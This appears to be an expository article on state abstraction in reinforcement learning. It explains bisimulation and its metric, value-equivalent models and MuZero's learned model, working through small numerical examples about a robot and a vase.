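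In another task, the robot saw which side to grasp and which slot to use, and then had to wait. Waiting required no information, but the robot had to remember both the side and the slot (2 bits) until the grasp, and then just the slot (1 bit) until the placement. If the slot had been shown again before the placement, the robot wouldn't have needed to remember it.

Li and colleagues also found that a task that requires little memory can still be hard to learn. On a standard memory test, networks had to remember two or three bits for 100 steps, and none of the 32 training runs succeeded.

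## When can different states be treated as one?

The robot can ignore the vase because neither its rewards nor its movements depend on it. Bisimulation is a precise test for this, and it works on any MDP. Computer scientists developed the idea around 1980 to decide when two concurrent programs behave alike, and Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to MDPs in 2003. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004, posted online in 2012), restate their definition. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states in the same group have, for every action:

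- the same expected reward
- the same total probability of moving to each group.

The second condition refers to groups, not individual states. The detour from the door leads to a hallway with a whole vase in one case and a broken vase in the other. These two states differ, but that doesn't matter if both belong to the same group.

To find the largest possible groups, one can start with all the states in one group and repeatedly split any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their probabilities of moving to the current groups. The procedure stops when no group needs splitting. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted this kind of procedure from methods for shrinking automata, which are simple abstract machines.

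In this example, the robot has two actions, "direct" and "detour", and either one takes it from the hallway to the desk, where the task ends. At the door, direct earns a reward of 1 and detour earns 0. Both earn 1 in the hallway and 0 at the desk, and the state of the vase doesn't affect any of these rewards. The first pass therefore splits the six states into three pairs, one for each location. The second pass splits nothing further, so the three-location model is the smallest that bisimulation allows.

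If breaking the vase reduced the robot's reward by 0.01, the two door states would need separate groups, because the direct route would give a reward of 0.99 in one and 1 in the other. The two hallway states could stay together, since the robot can't break the vase from there. So bisimulation can keep a feature in some places and ignore it in others, whereas Alver and Precup's kind of partial model either includes the vase everywhere or leaves it out. Both kinds of model leave out harm to the vase that doesn't affect the robot's reward.

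### A ladder of groupings

Bisimulation preserves more than an agent needs for a single task. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman ranked five kinds of state grouping by how much each preserves. Most concern action values. The value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking it there and then following a given policy. The action's optimal value is its value when the agent acts optimally afterwards.

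Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each grouping guarantees. For planning, they ask whether an optimal policy for the merged MDP is also optimal in the original. For learning, they consider Q-learning, a standard model-free method. It estimates each action's value and, after each step, moves that estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

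| What states in a group share | Planning with merged states | Q-learning with merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of moving to each group (bisimulation) | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Estimates may never settle, but the action they rank highest is optimal |
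| The best action only | Can fail | Can settle on a worse policy |

A grouping that meets the condition in one row also meets the conditions in the rows below it, so the lower rows allow larger groups. In the robot's original task, going direct is the best action at both the door and the hallway, with a value of 1. A grouping that preserves only the best action and its value can therefore merge those two locations. A planner using the merged state would value the direct action at 1 and the detour between 0.9 and 1, so it would still make the right choice. But if someone blocked the direct route from the door, the robot would need to know which of the two locations it was in, and the bisimulation grouping keeps that information.

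Walsh and colleagues use a small grid world to show that preserving optimal action values can require keeping facts the agent never uses. The agent can change a colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. Changing it never helps, but the value of that action varies with the colour, so the model has to include the colour as well as the agent's two coordinates. The two coordinates are enough if the model only has to preserve the best action and its value. One coordinate is enough to preserve the best action alone, but planning with only that coordinate produces a worse policy.

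Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give a simple example where this kind of grouping misleads a learner. An agent makes two moves, and rewards are not discounted. On the first move, left gives a reward of 0 and leads to a good room, while right gives 1 and leads to a poor room. In the good room, either move gives 3. In the poor room, left gives 0 and right gives 1. The highest possible total is 3, which the agent can get by going left and then right. Right is a best move in both rooms, so the agent doesn't need to know which one it is in, and a grouping that preserves only the best action can merge them.

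Once the rooms are merged, the learner has one value for both. Suppose it goes left and then earns 3. That raises its estimate for the merged room, which makes both first moves look better by the same amount. Going right still gives 1 more immediately, so the learner chooses right and gets a total of 2. A grouping that also preserves the best action's value would avoid this mistake by keeping the rooms separate, because that value is 3 in the good room and 1 in the poor room.

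Such groupings can still be useful if an agent applies them selectively. In a simulated taxi task, Jong and Stone found that the passenger's destination did not affect the best action until the passenger was aboard. They put each grouping inside a routine that the agent could choose to run, alongside its ordinary actions. If ignoring the destination led to poor results in some states, the agent could learn not to use the routine there.

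### How different are two states?

Exact bisimulation is sensitive to very small differences. With a penalty of 0.01 for breaking the vase, it separates the two door states as completely as it separates the door from the desk. Ferns and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a model usually come from data, so a small error in one of them can split states that belong together. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, add that exact grouping doesn't reduce the number of states when no two situations are exactly alike.

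Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between states, now called the bisimulation metric. In its usual form it is

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ]

Here P(·|s, a) gives the next-state probabilities after action a in state s, and W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. If each distribution is pictured as one unit of sand spread across the states, W is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, where moving a unit of sand from state u to state v takes d(u, v) units of work. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, one computes it much like a value function, by starting with zero for every pair of states and applying the formula repeatedly. Two states have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

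The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. With no steps left, all values and distances are zero, and the bound still holds each time we add a step. For any one action, the values of two states differ by at most the difference in reward plus γ times the difference in average next value. Moving a unit of probability from u to v changes that average by the difference between the values of u and v. This is at most d(u, v) by the previous step, so the averages differ by at most W. The optimal values of the two states differ by at most the largest difference for any single action, and the distance is at least that large because the formula takes the maximum over actions.

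Suppose state s leads to a prize of 1 with probability 0.6, state t leads to it with probability 0.5, and both otherwise lead to nothing. The prize state and the empty state are a distance of 1 apart, and rearranging one distribution into the other means moving 0.1 of the probability between them. With γ = 0.9,

d(s, t) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09

The optimal values are 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which also differ by 0.09. The bound can be looser. If a second action ended the task at once, with a reward of 0.3 in s and 0 in t, the distance would rise to 0.3, but the optimal values would stay the same because an optimal agent would never take that action.

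Small differences in reward add up if they last. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 on every step forever and another gives 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the distance between them satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.9d, so d = 1. Their values are 10 and 9.

The metric lets one merge states that are nearly alike, such as the two door states, which are only 0.01 apart. But the time needed to compute it grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006, posted online in 2012) looks for faster methods, but comparing every pair of states is still infeasible when each state is a camera image.

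### From a metric to a training loss

When the observations are images, researchers train a neural network called an encoder to turn each observation x into a latent state z. They choose training losses that should make observations with the same consequences produce similar latent states, rather than computing the groups explicitly.

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, use two losses, one for each condition in the definition of bisimulation. One network predicts the reward from the latent state and the action, and another predicts the distribution of the next latent state. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, write the losses for one step of experience as

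reward loss = (R̂(z, a) − r)²

next-latent loss = −log P̂(z′ | z, a)

where R̂ and P̂ are the two predictions, r is the actual reward and z′ is the encoding of the next observation. Gelada and colleagues found that DeepMDP recovered the simple structure beneath high-dimensional observations in an artificial environment. Adding its losses to a model-free agent also led to large improvements on Atari games.

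*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) explains that distances between DeepMDP's latent states give an upper bound on the bisimulation distance. Observations with close latent states must therefore have similar consequences, but the reverse need not hold. For example, in the robot's original task, an encoder that kept information about the vase could minimize both errors, because the vase's next state is as predictable as the robot's next location.

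Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trains the distances directly. It takes two stored observations, encodes them as z₁ and z₂, and compares the gap between them with an estimate of the bisimulation metric:

metric loss = ( ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ · W )²

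The first term is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two latent states, and W is the Wasserstein distance between their predicted next-latent distributions. If the rewards are 0.3 and 0.1, W is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the target distance is |0.3 − 0.1| + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the latent states are 0.8 apart, the loss is (0.8 − 0.65)² = 0.0225, and training moves them closer together. For two observations that differ only in the vase, the true target is zero, so the loss penalizes an encoder that keeps the vase.

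DBC departs from the exact metric by replacing the maximum over actions with the actions of the agent's current policy, as Roh, Bae and Choi (2026) explain in *PAMD*. Luo and colleagues show that this weakens the guarantee, even if the policy is optimal. Suppose two routes are equally good but one gives its reward sooner, and the policy picks between them according to the colour of the wallpaper. Two observations that differ only in wallpaper then have different immediate rewards, so the metric treats them as different. DBC also takes its rewards from stored experience, much of which comes from older policies, and its predictions of the next latent state contain errors.

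### Self-prediction

In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) found that many methods with different origins all require the latent state to predict its own next value. They call this self-prediction. Together, self-prediction and reward prediction give the conditions for bisimulation in an MDP and, for histories in a POMDP, the two conditions that Subramanian and colleagues set for an information state.

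Self-prediction isn't enough by itself, because an encoder that gives every observation the same latent state predicts the next one perfectly. Reward prediction rules this out in any task where rewards vary. But Ni and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't need a separate reward loss if it has learned the optimal action values from its latent states and also meets the self-prediction condition. It can then recover the expected reward:

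r = Q(z, a) − γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) ]

Q(z, a) is the optimal value of action a in latent state z. At the robot's door, the detour is worth 0.9 and the best action in the hallway is worth 1, so the reward for the detour is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. This result means that a model-free agent can aim for the same grouping as DeepMDP by adding a single loss for predicting the next latent state. *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Kang and colleagues, 2022) uses a criterion closer to value equivalence. Its main loss requires the predicted and actual latent states to give the same action values, but doesn't require the states themselves to match.

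In self-prediction, the same encoder produces both the prediction and its target, so training that adjusts both can reduce the error by making all the latent states more alike. The usual remedy is to hold the target fixed during each update, which Ni and colleagues prove prevents this collapse in a simplified linear setting. In their experiments with simulated robots, 50-dimensional latent states came to use far fewer dimensions when training also adjusted the target, and the agents earned less reward.

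Adding the self-prediction loss, with its target held fixed, greatly improved a model-free agent on every simulated robot except the humanoid. Ni and colleagues then added between 16 and 256 irrelevant random numbers to each observation. As the noise increased, agents trained to predict whole observations got worse much faster than self-predicting ones. The plain model-free agent did worse than the observation-predicting agents, even though it didn't have to predict the noise. In 20 small grid worlds with clean observations and rare rewards, agents that predicted observations did best, followed by self-predicting agents and then the model-free agent.

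### Does the metric itself help?

DBC and its successors combine a metric loss with several other components, so a good score doesn't show that the metric is responsible. To separate these effects, Luo and colleagues compared five metric-learning methods with two baselines that have no metric loss, DeepMDP and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is the model-free algorithm underlying all the methods in the study. The tests covered 370 combinations of task and noise with simulated robots, which the agents observed through either numerical readings or images. The noise included random numbers added to the readings, and photographs, videos or random pixels behind the robot.

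Earlier studies had mostly judged these methods by the reward they earned. Luo and colleagues also measured how well an encoder filtered out noise, using what they call the denoising factor:

DF = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the latent states of two observations that show the same task-relevant state with different noise. N is the average distance for two observations drawn at random. A perfect encoder has P = 0 and scores 1. If P is 1 and N is 3, the score is 0.5.

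SimSR did best on most tasks with numerical readings and RAP on most tasks with images, but the baselines SAC and DeepMDP were competitive on both. DBC, which other studies often use for comparison, consistently did worst. Greyscale video backgrounds, the field's usual test of robustness, were hardly more difficult for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background, so many earlier claims of robustness rest on an easy test.

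Much of SimSR's advantage on numerical readings came from parts other than its metric. It scored far lower without its self-prediction loss. It also normalises its latent states (rescales them to a standard size). When Luo and colleagues added a similar step to DeepMDP, DeepMDP performed about as well as SimSR overall. Its score on one hard task, turning an object with a simulated finger, rose from 168 to 926 out of 1,000.

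The most direct test trained a separate encoder on only the metric loss while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data, so the choice of metric didn't affect the agent's behaviour. On six tasks, the metric losses filtered out some noise, but less than a self-prediction loss did. Using both generally worked no better than self-prediction alone.

Self-prediction may already push the encoder towards the grouping that the metric describes, leaving the metric loss little to add. This explanation fits the theory of Ni and colleagues. Another possible cause is that all five methods only approximate the bisimulation metric. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact metric would filter out this kind of noise perfectly, so their results are stronger evidence against the metric losses in current use than against the metric itself. The results also come mostly from tasks in which simulated robots move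 about, and all the agents were built on SAC.

Later work has pursued both metric losses and prediction. Roh and colleagues try to improve the metric loss, arguing that a fixed formula for the distance between latent states is too rigid, while a fully flexible network can match the target distances without improving the encoder. As a compromise, they learn how much weight to give each direction in the latent space, separately for each pair of states. This substantially improved several bisimulation-based methods on image tasks, but the comparison was with the same methods using fixed distances, so it doesn't show that a metric loss adds anything to self-prediction. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) instead replaces the metric's Wasserstein term with a loss for predicting the environment's dynamics.

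## What is a value-equivalent model, and when does it become the true model?

Bisimulation is a relation between states, whereas value equivalence is a relation between models. A planner that works by Bellman updates uses its model only to compute them, so two models that give the same updates lead it to the same plan, however much their predictions differ. In 2020 Grimm and colleagues turned this observation into a definition. Choose a set of policies Π and a set V of functions that each assign a number to every state. A model is value-equivalent to the environment, with respect to Π and V, if

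T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

Here T_π is the environment's Bellman operator for the policy π, and T̃_π is the same operator computed from the model's rewards and next-state probabilities.

Suppose an action leads to three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and v assigns them 0, 1 and 2. The expected value of v is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. A model with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 also gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If that model has the right reward, its update for v is correct, although all three of its probabilities are wrong.

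### Value-aware model learning

The idea of value equivalence predates its definition. Maximum likelihood estimation, the usual way to learn a model, picks the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. In a 2017 paper, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski set out value-aware model learning (VAML), which instead trains the model to get Bellman updates right. Because the value function the agent will need isn't known in advance, VAML minimises the worst error across a set of candidates. Farahmand's later version, IterVAML, uses the agent's current estimate of the value function. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) describes another descendant, VaGraM, which weights each error in the predicted next state by how steeply the value function changes in that direction. Errors that barely affect value therefore add little to the training loss.

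Such losses can favor an incorrect model when training compares one next state sampled from the model with one from the environment. Suppose the next state is equally likely to have a value of 0 or 1. A model that samples from the true probabilities disagrees with the environment half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a state with a value of 0.4 has a lower average squared error, (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26, even though the correct expected value is 0.5. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that value-aware losses, as normally used, don't always recover the correct model and value function, and proposes corrections. *λ-models* (2023) warns that these losses may also be too weak to keep learning stable, and recommends adding a self-prediction loss.

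### Why the set of models can only shrink

Each policy and function in the definition adds a requirement. Including more policies or functions can remove models from the value-equivalent set but never add any, because a model that meets the longer list of requirements also meets the shorter one. The true model is always in the set because it meets every requirement.

When the value-equivalence test includes all policies and all functions, only the true model passes. The function that is zero everywhere shows the reward for each action, because the Bellman update then contains only the reward. With the reward known, a function that is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere shows the probability of moving to that state. If an agent can't represent the true model, perhaps because its network is too small, then none of the models it can represent will pass.

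Adding a function to V or a policy to the set of policies doesn't always place a new requirement on the model. If the agent knows the rewards and its model gives the right updates for v and w, it also gives the right update for 2v − 3w, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. The same holds for every weighted sum of functions in V (the span of V). Policies can be combined in the same way, with weights that can differ from state to state. A policy that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second therefore cover every policy that chooses between the two, including those that do so at random. An environment with |A| actions needs only |A| policies, one for each action.

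If the agent also has to learn the rewards, the weights on the functions must sum to one (Grimm et al., 2022), because an error in the reward can cancel out an error in the probabilities. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a model puts the expected next value of v too low by 1 and the reward too high by 0.9. The errors cancel for v, so its update is correct. For 2v, the expected next value is too low by 2, so the update is 0.9 too low.

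### Counting what remains free

Consider an environment with three states and two actions, in which every transition has a positive probability and the agent knows the rewards. Each of the six state-action pairs has three next-state probabilities. Because these sum to one, only two are free per pair, so the transition model has 12 free numbers.

If we now require value equivalence for two policies that together cover both actions in every state, a function v that isn't constant adds one equation for each state-action pair. This leaves one free number per pair, or 6 in total. In the example with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probabilities can still move towards 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 without changing the expected value of v. Adding a second function removes the remaining free numbers, so the model must be the true one, unless that function is a weighted sum of v and a constant. For instance,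 a function that is 1 in the first state and 0 in the others fixes the first probability at 0.5, and the expected value of v then fixes the other two.

Grimm and colleagues prove a general upper bound on the number of free dimensions that remain,

|S|(|S||A| − mk)

for m policies and k functions, where no policy or function is redundant in the sense of the spans above. With three states and both actions covered, this is 3(6 − 2k).

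| Functions | Bound | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 12 |
| One non-constant function | 12 | 6 |
| A suitable second function | 6 | 0 |

The bound is too high by 6 each time because its proof treats all 18 probabilities as free. But every model already gives the right expected value for a constant function because its probabilities sum to one. Counting the constant as one of the k functions makes the bound exact here. The bound is then 12 for the constant alone, 6 with v added and 0 with both functions added.

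The count assumes that all probabilities are positive, because fewer functions can be enough when some probabilities are zero and can't go any lower. For example, if an action always leads to the one state where v is highest, matching v alone fixes all three of its probabilities. If the agent also has to learn the six rewards, it starts with 18 free numbers and needs three functions rather than two. In that case, a constant function helps because it fixes the rewards.

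In larger environments, identifying the true model takes nearly as many functions as there are states. An agent rarely needs that many. If it can represent values only as weighted sums of ten features, a model that is value-equivalent for those ten features works as well for it as any other model.

### Value equivalence against maximum likelihood

A model with limited capacity has to get some things wrong, and the training loss determines which ones. Grimm and colleagues illustrate this with a small environment in which the agent earns a reward of 1 each time it enters state 1. From states 2 and 3 it always returns to state 1. In state 1 it chooses between actions a and b, and the better action is the one more likely to keep it there. The agent's model is constrained to give states 1 and 3 the same probability.

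| Next-state probabilities from state 1 | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

Maximum likelihood gets the probability of state 2 right and splits the rest evenly between states 1 and 3. An agent that plans with this model estimates only a 30% chance that action a will keep it in state 1, so it chooses b. It then earns a reward every 1.6 steps on average instead of every 1.4. The model in the third row was trained on a function that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. It gives state 1 a probability as close to the true 0.6 as its flaw allows, and the agent correctly chooses a. But the model describes the environment poorly. It rules out state 2, which follows 40% of the time, and gives a probability of one half to state 3, which never follows.

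Grimm and colleagues also compared the two methods on three standard tasks. In Catch (250 states), a paddle intercepts falling balls; in Four Rooms (68 states), an agent walks to a rewarding corner; and in Cart-pole, which has continuous states, a cart balances a pole. The models learned from a million transitions generated by a random policy. Grimm and colleagues limited each model's capacity by restricting the rank of its matrices, which for a table of transition probabilities is roughly the number of separate patterns it can combine. They ran each comparison 30 times.

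In the first set of experiments, on Catch and Four Rooms, V contained the true value functions of randomly chosen policies. The value-equivalent models led to better policies in every comparison, especially when capacity was low. But Grimm and colleagues had computed those value functions from the environment's true dynamics, which a learning agent doesn't have. The second set is a fairer test because its functions came from what the agent could represent. They were indicators of clusters of similar states for Catch, and five random neural networks, redrawn at every update, for Cart-pole. Value equivalence again did better overall, sometimes by a wide margin. These tasks are tiny, and Grimm and colleagues deliberately limited the models' capacity, so the results mainly support the claim that value equivalence makes better use of a model that is too small.

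### Several steps at once, and proper value equivalence

The original definition compares single Bellman updates. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) compares k updates in a row, which it calls order-k value equivalence. This allows models that behave less like the environment. Suppose an environment alternates between states A and B, with a reward of 1 on leaving A and 0 on leaving B. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward over two steps is 1 from A and 0.9 from B. Now suppose a model's state never changes, and each step gives a reward of 0.526 in A and 0.474 in B. Its discounted reward over two steps is 0.526 × 1.9 ≈ 1 from A and 0.474 × 1.9 ≈ 0.9 from B. After two steps, both the model and the environment are back in the state where they started. The model therefore gives the right two-step update for every function, though most of its one-step updates are wrong.

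A model that gives the right two-step update for every function also gives the right four-step and six-step updates, since these repeat the two-step one, but it need not give the right three-step update. As the number of steps k grows, the starting function matters less because the update multiplies it by γ^k, and in the limit only the policy's value function remains. A model is proper value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value function. The motionless model meets this condition, with values of 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B, the same as in the environment.

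Proper value equivalence removes the need to choose V, since it uses each policy's own value function. It is also easy to check, because a model qualifies for a policy exactly when applying the model's Bellman operator once leaves the policy's true value function unchanged.

A model that is proper value-equivalent for every deterministic policy is sufficient for optimal planning. Suppose an agent finds a policy that is optimal in such a model. If that policy weren't optimal in the environment, some other deterministic policy would have a higher value there in at least one state. The model gives both policies their true values, so the other policy would also have a higher value in the model, contradicting the first policy's optimality there. Without further information about the environment, one can't safely leave out any deterministic policy, because it might be the only optimal one and the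 model could then undervalue it.

This form of equivalence can ignore features that the original form, applied to all functions, has to capture. In the robot example, once the robot leaves the door, the rest of its reward depends only on whether it is in the hallway or at the desk. A model in which the direct route leaves the vase whole therefore still gives every policy its true value. But suppose a function is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. At the door with a whole vase, the environment's update for going direct is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the model's is 1. This form of equivalence doesn't require the two updates to match, because the function isn't the value function of any policy for this reward.

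The freedom in the robot's case comes from a feature that doesn't affect any value function. Proper value equivalence doesn't always leave such freedom. In the three-state environment, four deterministic policies take a given action in a given state. If two of their value functions are suitable, in the sense of the count above, those two determine the action's transition probabilities in that state. If this holds for every state and action, proper value equivalence also leaves only the true model.

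Grimm and colleagues tested these ideas in a version of Four Rooms with 104 states. They trained 120 randomly initialised models for each of several values of k and found that the trained models differed more from one another as k grew. One proper value-equivalent model moved the agent diagonally, which the environment never does. When they limited the models' capacity, training on deterministic policies led to better plans than training on policies that included random choices. With four actions there are more than 10^62 deterministic policies, so they trained these models on a sample of 100,000.

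They also tried adding policies at a larger scale, using the game-playing agent MuZero. MuZero's training loss bounds a proper value-equivalence error for its current policy alone, so they stored value functions from earlier policies and trained the model to predict those as well. Across 57 Atari games, average scores rose in 32 and fell in 21, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.044). This is modest evidence that the extra policies help, since each game had three runs and the gains were uneven.

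### What an approximate match guarantees

A learned model will rarely match any update exactly, so in 2022 Grimm and colleagues allowed an error of up to ε in each k-step update. An agent also has only estimates of the value functions it trains on. Suppose V contains an estimate of every policy's value function, each within ε_v of the truth. An agent that plans optimally in the model then loses at most

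2(ε + 2γ^k ε_v) / (1 − γ^k)

compared with the best policy. With γ = 0.9, one-step updates and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 if the value functions are exact and 0.56 if each may be off by 0.01. With five-step updates and the same two errors, the bound falls to 0.11, though small errors are usually harder to achieve over five steps than over one.

The guarantee extends to any set of functions V, but it weakens as the environment's value functions get farther from the nearest functions that can be built from V. A larger V can come closer to all the value functions, but a small model will then match each function in V less accurately. Grimm and colleagues demonstrated this in Four Rooms with between 1 and 19 random functions and models of varying rank. Some low-rank models produced better plans when trained on fewer functions. Adding functions to V can therefore make a small model worse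 for planning even while the model is still far from the true one.

### More policies, more functions, more rewards

The requirements on a model can grow in three ways, which lead to the true model at different rates. Under the original definition, new policies add no requirements once the policies already included cover every action in every state. Under the proper definition, a new policy can still add requirements after that point because it brings a new value function.

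Adding functions is the most direct way to narrow the set of value-equivalent models to the true one. In the three-state environment, if the rewards are known and the policies cover both actions, two suitable functions are enough to determine all the transition probabilities.

Adding reward functions can rule out more models because it gives the same policy new value functions to match. Suppose the agent knows each reward function and follows one policy. The value of a state is then the sum, over all states, of the reward in each state times the expected discounted number of visits to it. With enough different reward functions, correct values determine the numbers of visits, and these determine the policy's transition probabilities. For three states, two reward functions are enough if neither is a weighted sum of the other and a constant. With two policies that cover both actions, proper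 value equivalence then fixes all 12 free transition probabilities. For the robot, one extra reward function that rewards keeping the vase unbroken would rule out any model that wrongly predicts what happens to the vase.

All this concerns what a model must contain if its values are right. Richens and colleagues recover probabilities from an agent's choices alone, which requires a separate argument.

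### More than choosing the right action

An agent can choose correctly with a model that isn't value-equivalent in any useful sense. If the robot's model put the reward for the direct route at 2 instead of 1, the robot would still go straight to the desk. But the model's updates would be wrong for every function and every policy that might take that route. In the comparison with maximum likelihood, the better model put the chance of staying in state 1 at 0.5 instead of the true 0.6, which was also close enough to pick the right action.

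Proper value equivalence over all deterministic policies requires a model to give the correct values even for policies that no competent agent would follow. A planner that compares many policies may need those values, but an agent that has already found the best action doesn't. Similarly, a grouping of states that preserves only the best action needs far less detail than one that preserves action values under every policy. So an agent's success at one task is weak evidence that its model is value-equivalent for any large set of policies and functions.

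### Choosing what to model by counting bits

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treat the choice of model as a problem of lossy compression, like deciding how much detail to keep in a photograph. They use rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that gives the fewest bits needed to keep an error below some limit. Let M* be the environment, about which the agent is uncertain, and M̃ a simplified version of it. Then

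R(D) = min I(M*; M̃), subject to E[d(M*, M̃)] ≤ D

I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the simplified version carries about the real environment. The distortion d is the square of the largest gap between the simplified version's Bellman updates and the real environment's, over all states and the chosen policies and functions. At D = 0 the condition is exact value equivalence. Smaller sets of policies and functions never need more bits, which parallels the result that larger sets leave fewer value-equivalent models.

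Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm modifies posterior sampling, a standard method for learning by exploration. In each episode, the agent draws one possible environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment, and updates its beliefs. An agent using the standard method keeps trying to learn everything about the environment. Their agent simplifies each sampled environment before planning, so it explores only to learn what is needed for the simplified version.

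They illustrate the benefit with an environment made of many smaller environments that run in parallel, where the nth gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. They suggest that an agent can do well by learning only the first few. The limits alone don't guarantee this, because many small rewards can add up. Environments 101 to 10,000 could together give up to 4.6 per step, compared with 5.2 for the first 100. If the limits were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the environments after the third would together give less than 1/8, and the agent could safely ignore them.

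For K episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the agent's expected total regret by

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D

The first term is the regret from learning the simplified environment, and the second is the regret from simplifying it. If D is 0.0001 and each episode has 10 steps, simplifying adds at most 0.2 regret per episode, out of a possible 10. If the agent also has to learn only 100 bits instead of 10,000, the first term becomes ten times smaller for the same Γ, which limits how much regret the agent may incur for each bit it learns. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that this limit exists and leave the proof to future work. The bound also requires the distortion to cover every deterministic policy and every value function.

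The guarantee improves under a weaker requirement, where the distortion compares only the optimal action values. The bound for exact equivalence in a finite environment then grows with √(|S|H) instead of |S|, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 states and 10 steps per episode, that is about 32 instead of 100. The theory also gives the smallest error an agent can achieve when it can acquire and keep only a fixed number of bits.

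The algorithm isn't yet a practical way to build a small agent. In a companion paper, *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Arumugam and Van Roy leave open how to implement it in concrete settings. The agent must also hold beliefs about the full environment to simplify it, so the method reduces what the agent must learn but not the range of possibilities it must represent.

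## How does MuZero learn a model without predicting observations?

MuZero is a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games by searching ahead in a model it had learned from its own play. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had mastered the three board games by playing against itself, but its search needed the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search uses a neural network for all of this, and gets the legal moves from the environment only at the current position.

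MuZero's training does not require the network to predict the next board or screen. The Predictron, from 2017, had already learned an abstract model whose predicted rewards added up to the right value, but that model had no actions. TreeQN added actions by building a small search tree into the network. Value Prediction Networks, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call perhaps the closest precursor, trained a model on the actions the agent had taken. They predicted rewards and values but no policy, so their search had no learned way to choose which actions to try first.

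### Three functions

The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and returns a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a policy p and a value v.

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

In Atari, h receives the last 32 screens (about 885,000 numbers) and the last 32 actions, and outputs 9,216 numbers. Those numbers only have to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy, so they don't have to describe the screen or the game's true state.

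### One decision

MuZero chooses actions with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures one state at a time. Each simulation starts at the current latent state and follows the highest-scoring actions until it reaches an action it hasn't tried. It calls g and f once to add the resulting state, then updates the value estimates along the path. The score of action a in state s is

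Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · c · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average discounted return found so far, P is the probability f assigns to the action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor c starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.29 after 800 simulations. The second term favours actions that have high probability under the policy but have rarely been tried in the search.

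Suppose the robot from the earlier example is at the door, early in training. Its model predicts rewards correctly and assigns the desk a value of 0, but it assigns the hallway a value of 0.2 instead of 1. The policy gives each action a probability of 0.5. Values in this example lie between 0 and 1, so we can skip the rescaling that MuZero applies in games with larger scores.

Both scores start at zero. If the first simulation tries the detour, the model returns a reward of 0 and a state value of 0.2, so Q for the detour is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The untried direct route now scores 0.63 and the detour 0.49, so the second simulation takes the direct route and gets the reward of 1. The direct route keeps the higher score through the eleventh simulation. These later simulations continue past the desk because MuZero's search doesn't stop at the end of a task, so the network has to learn that no more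 reward follows.
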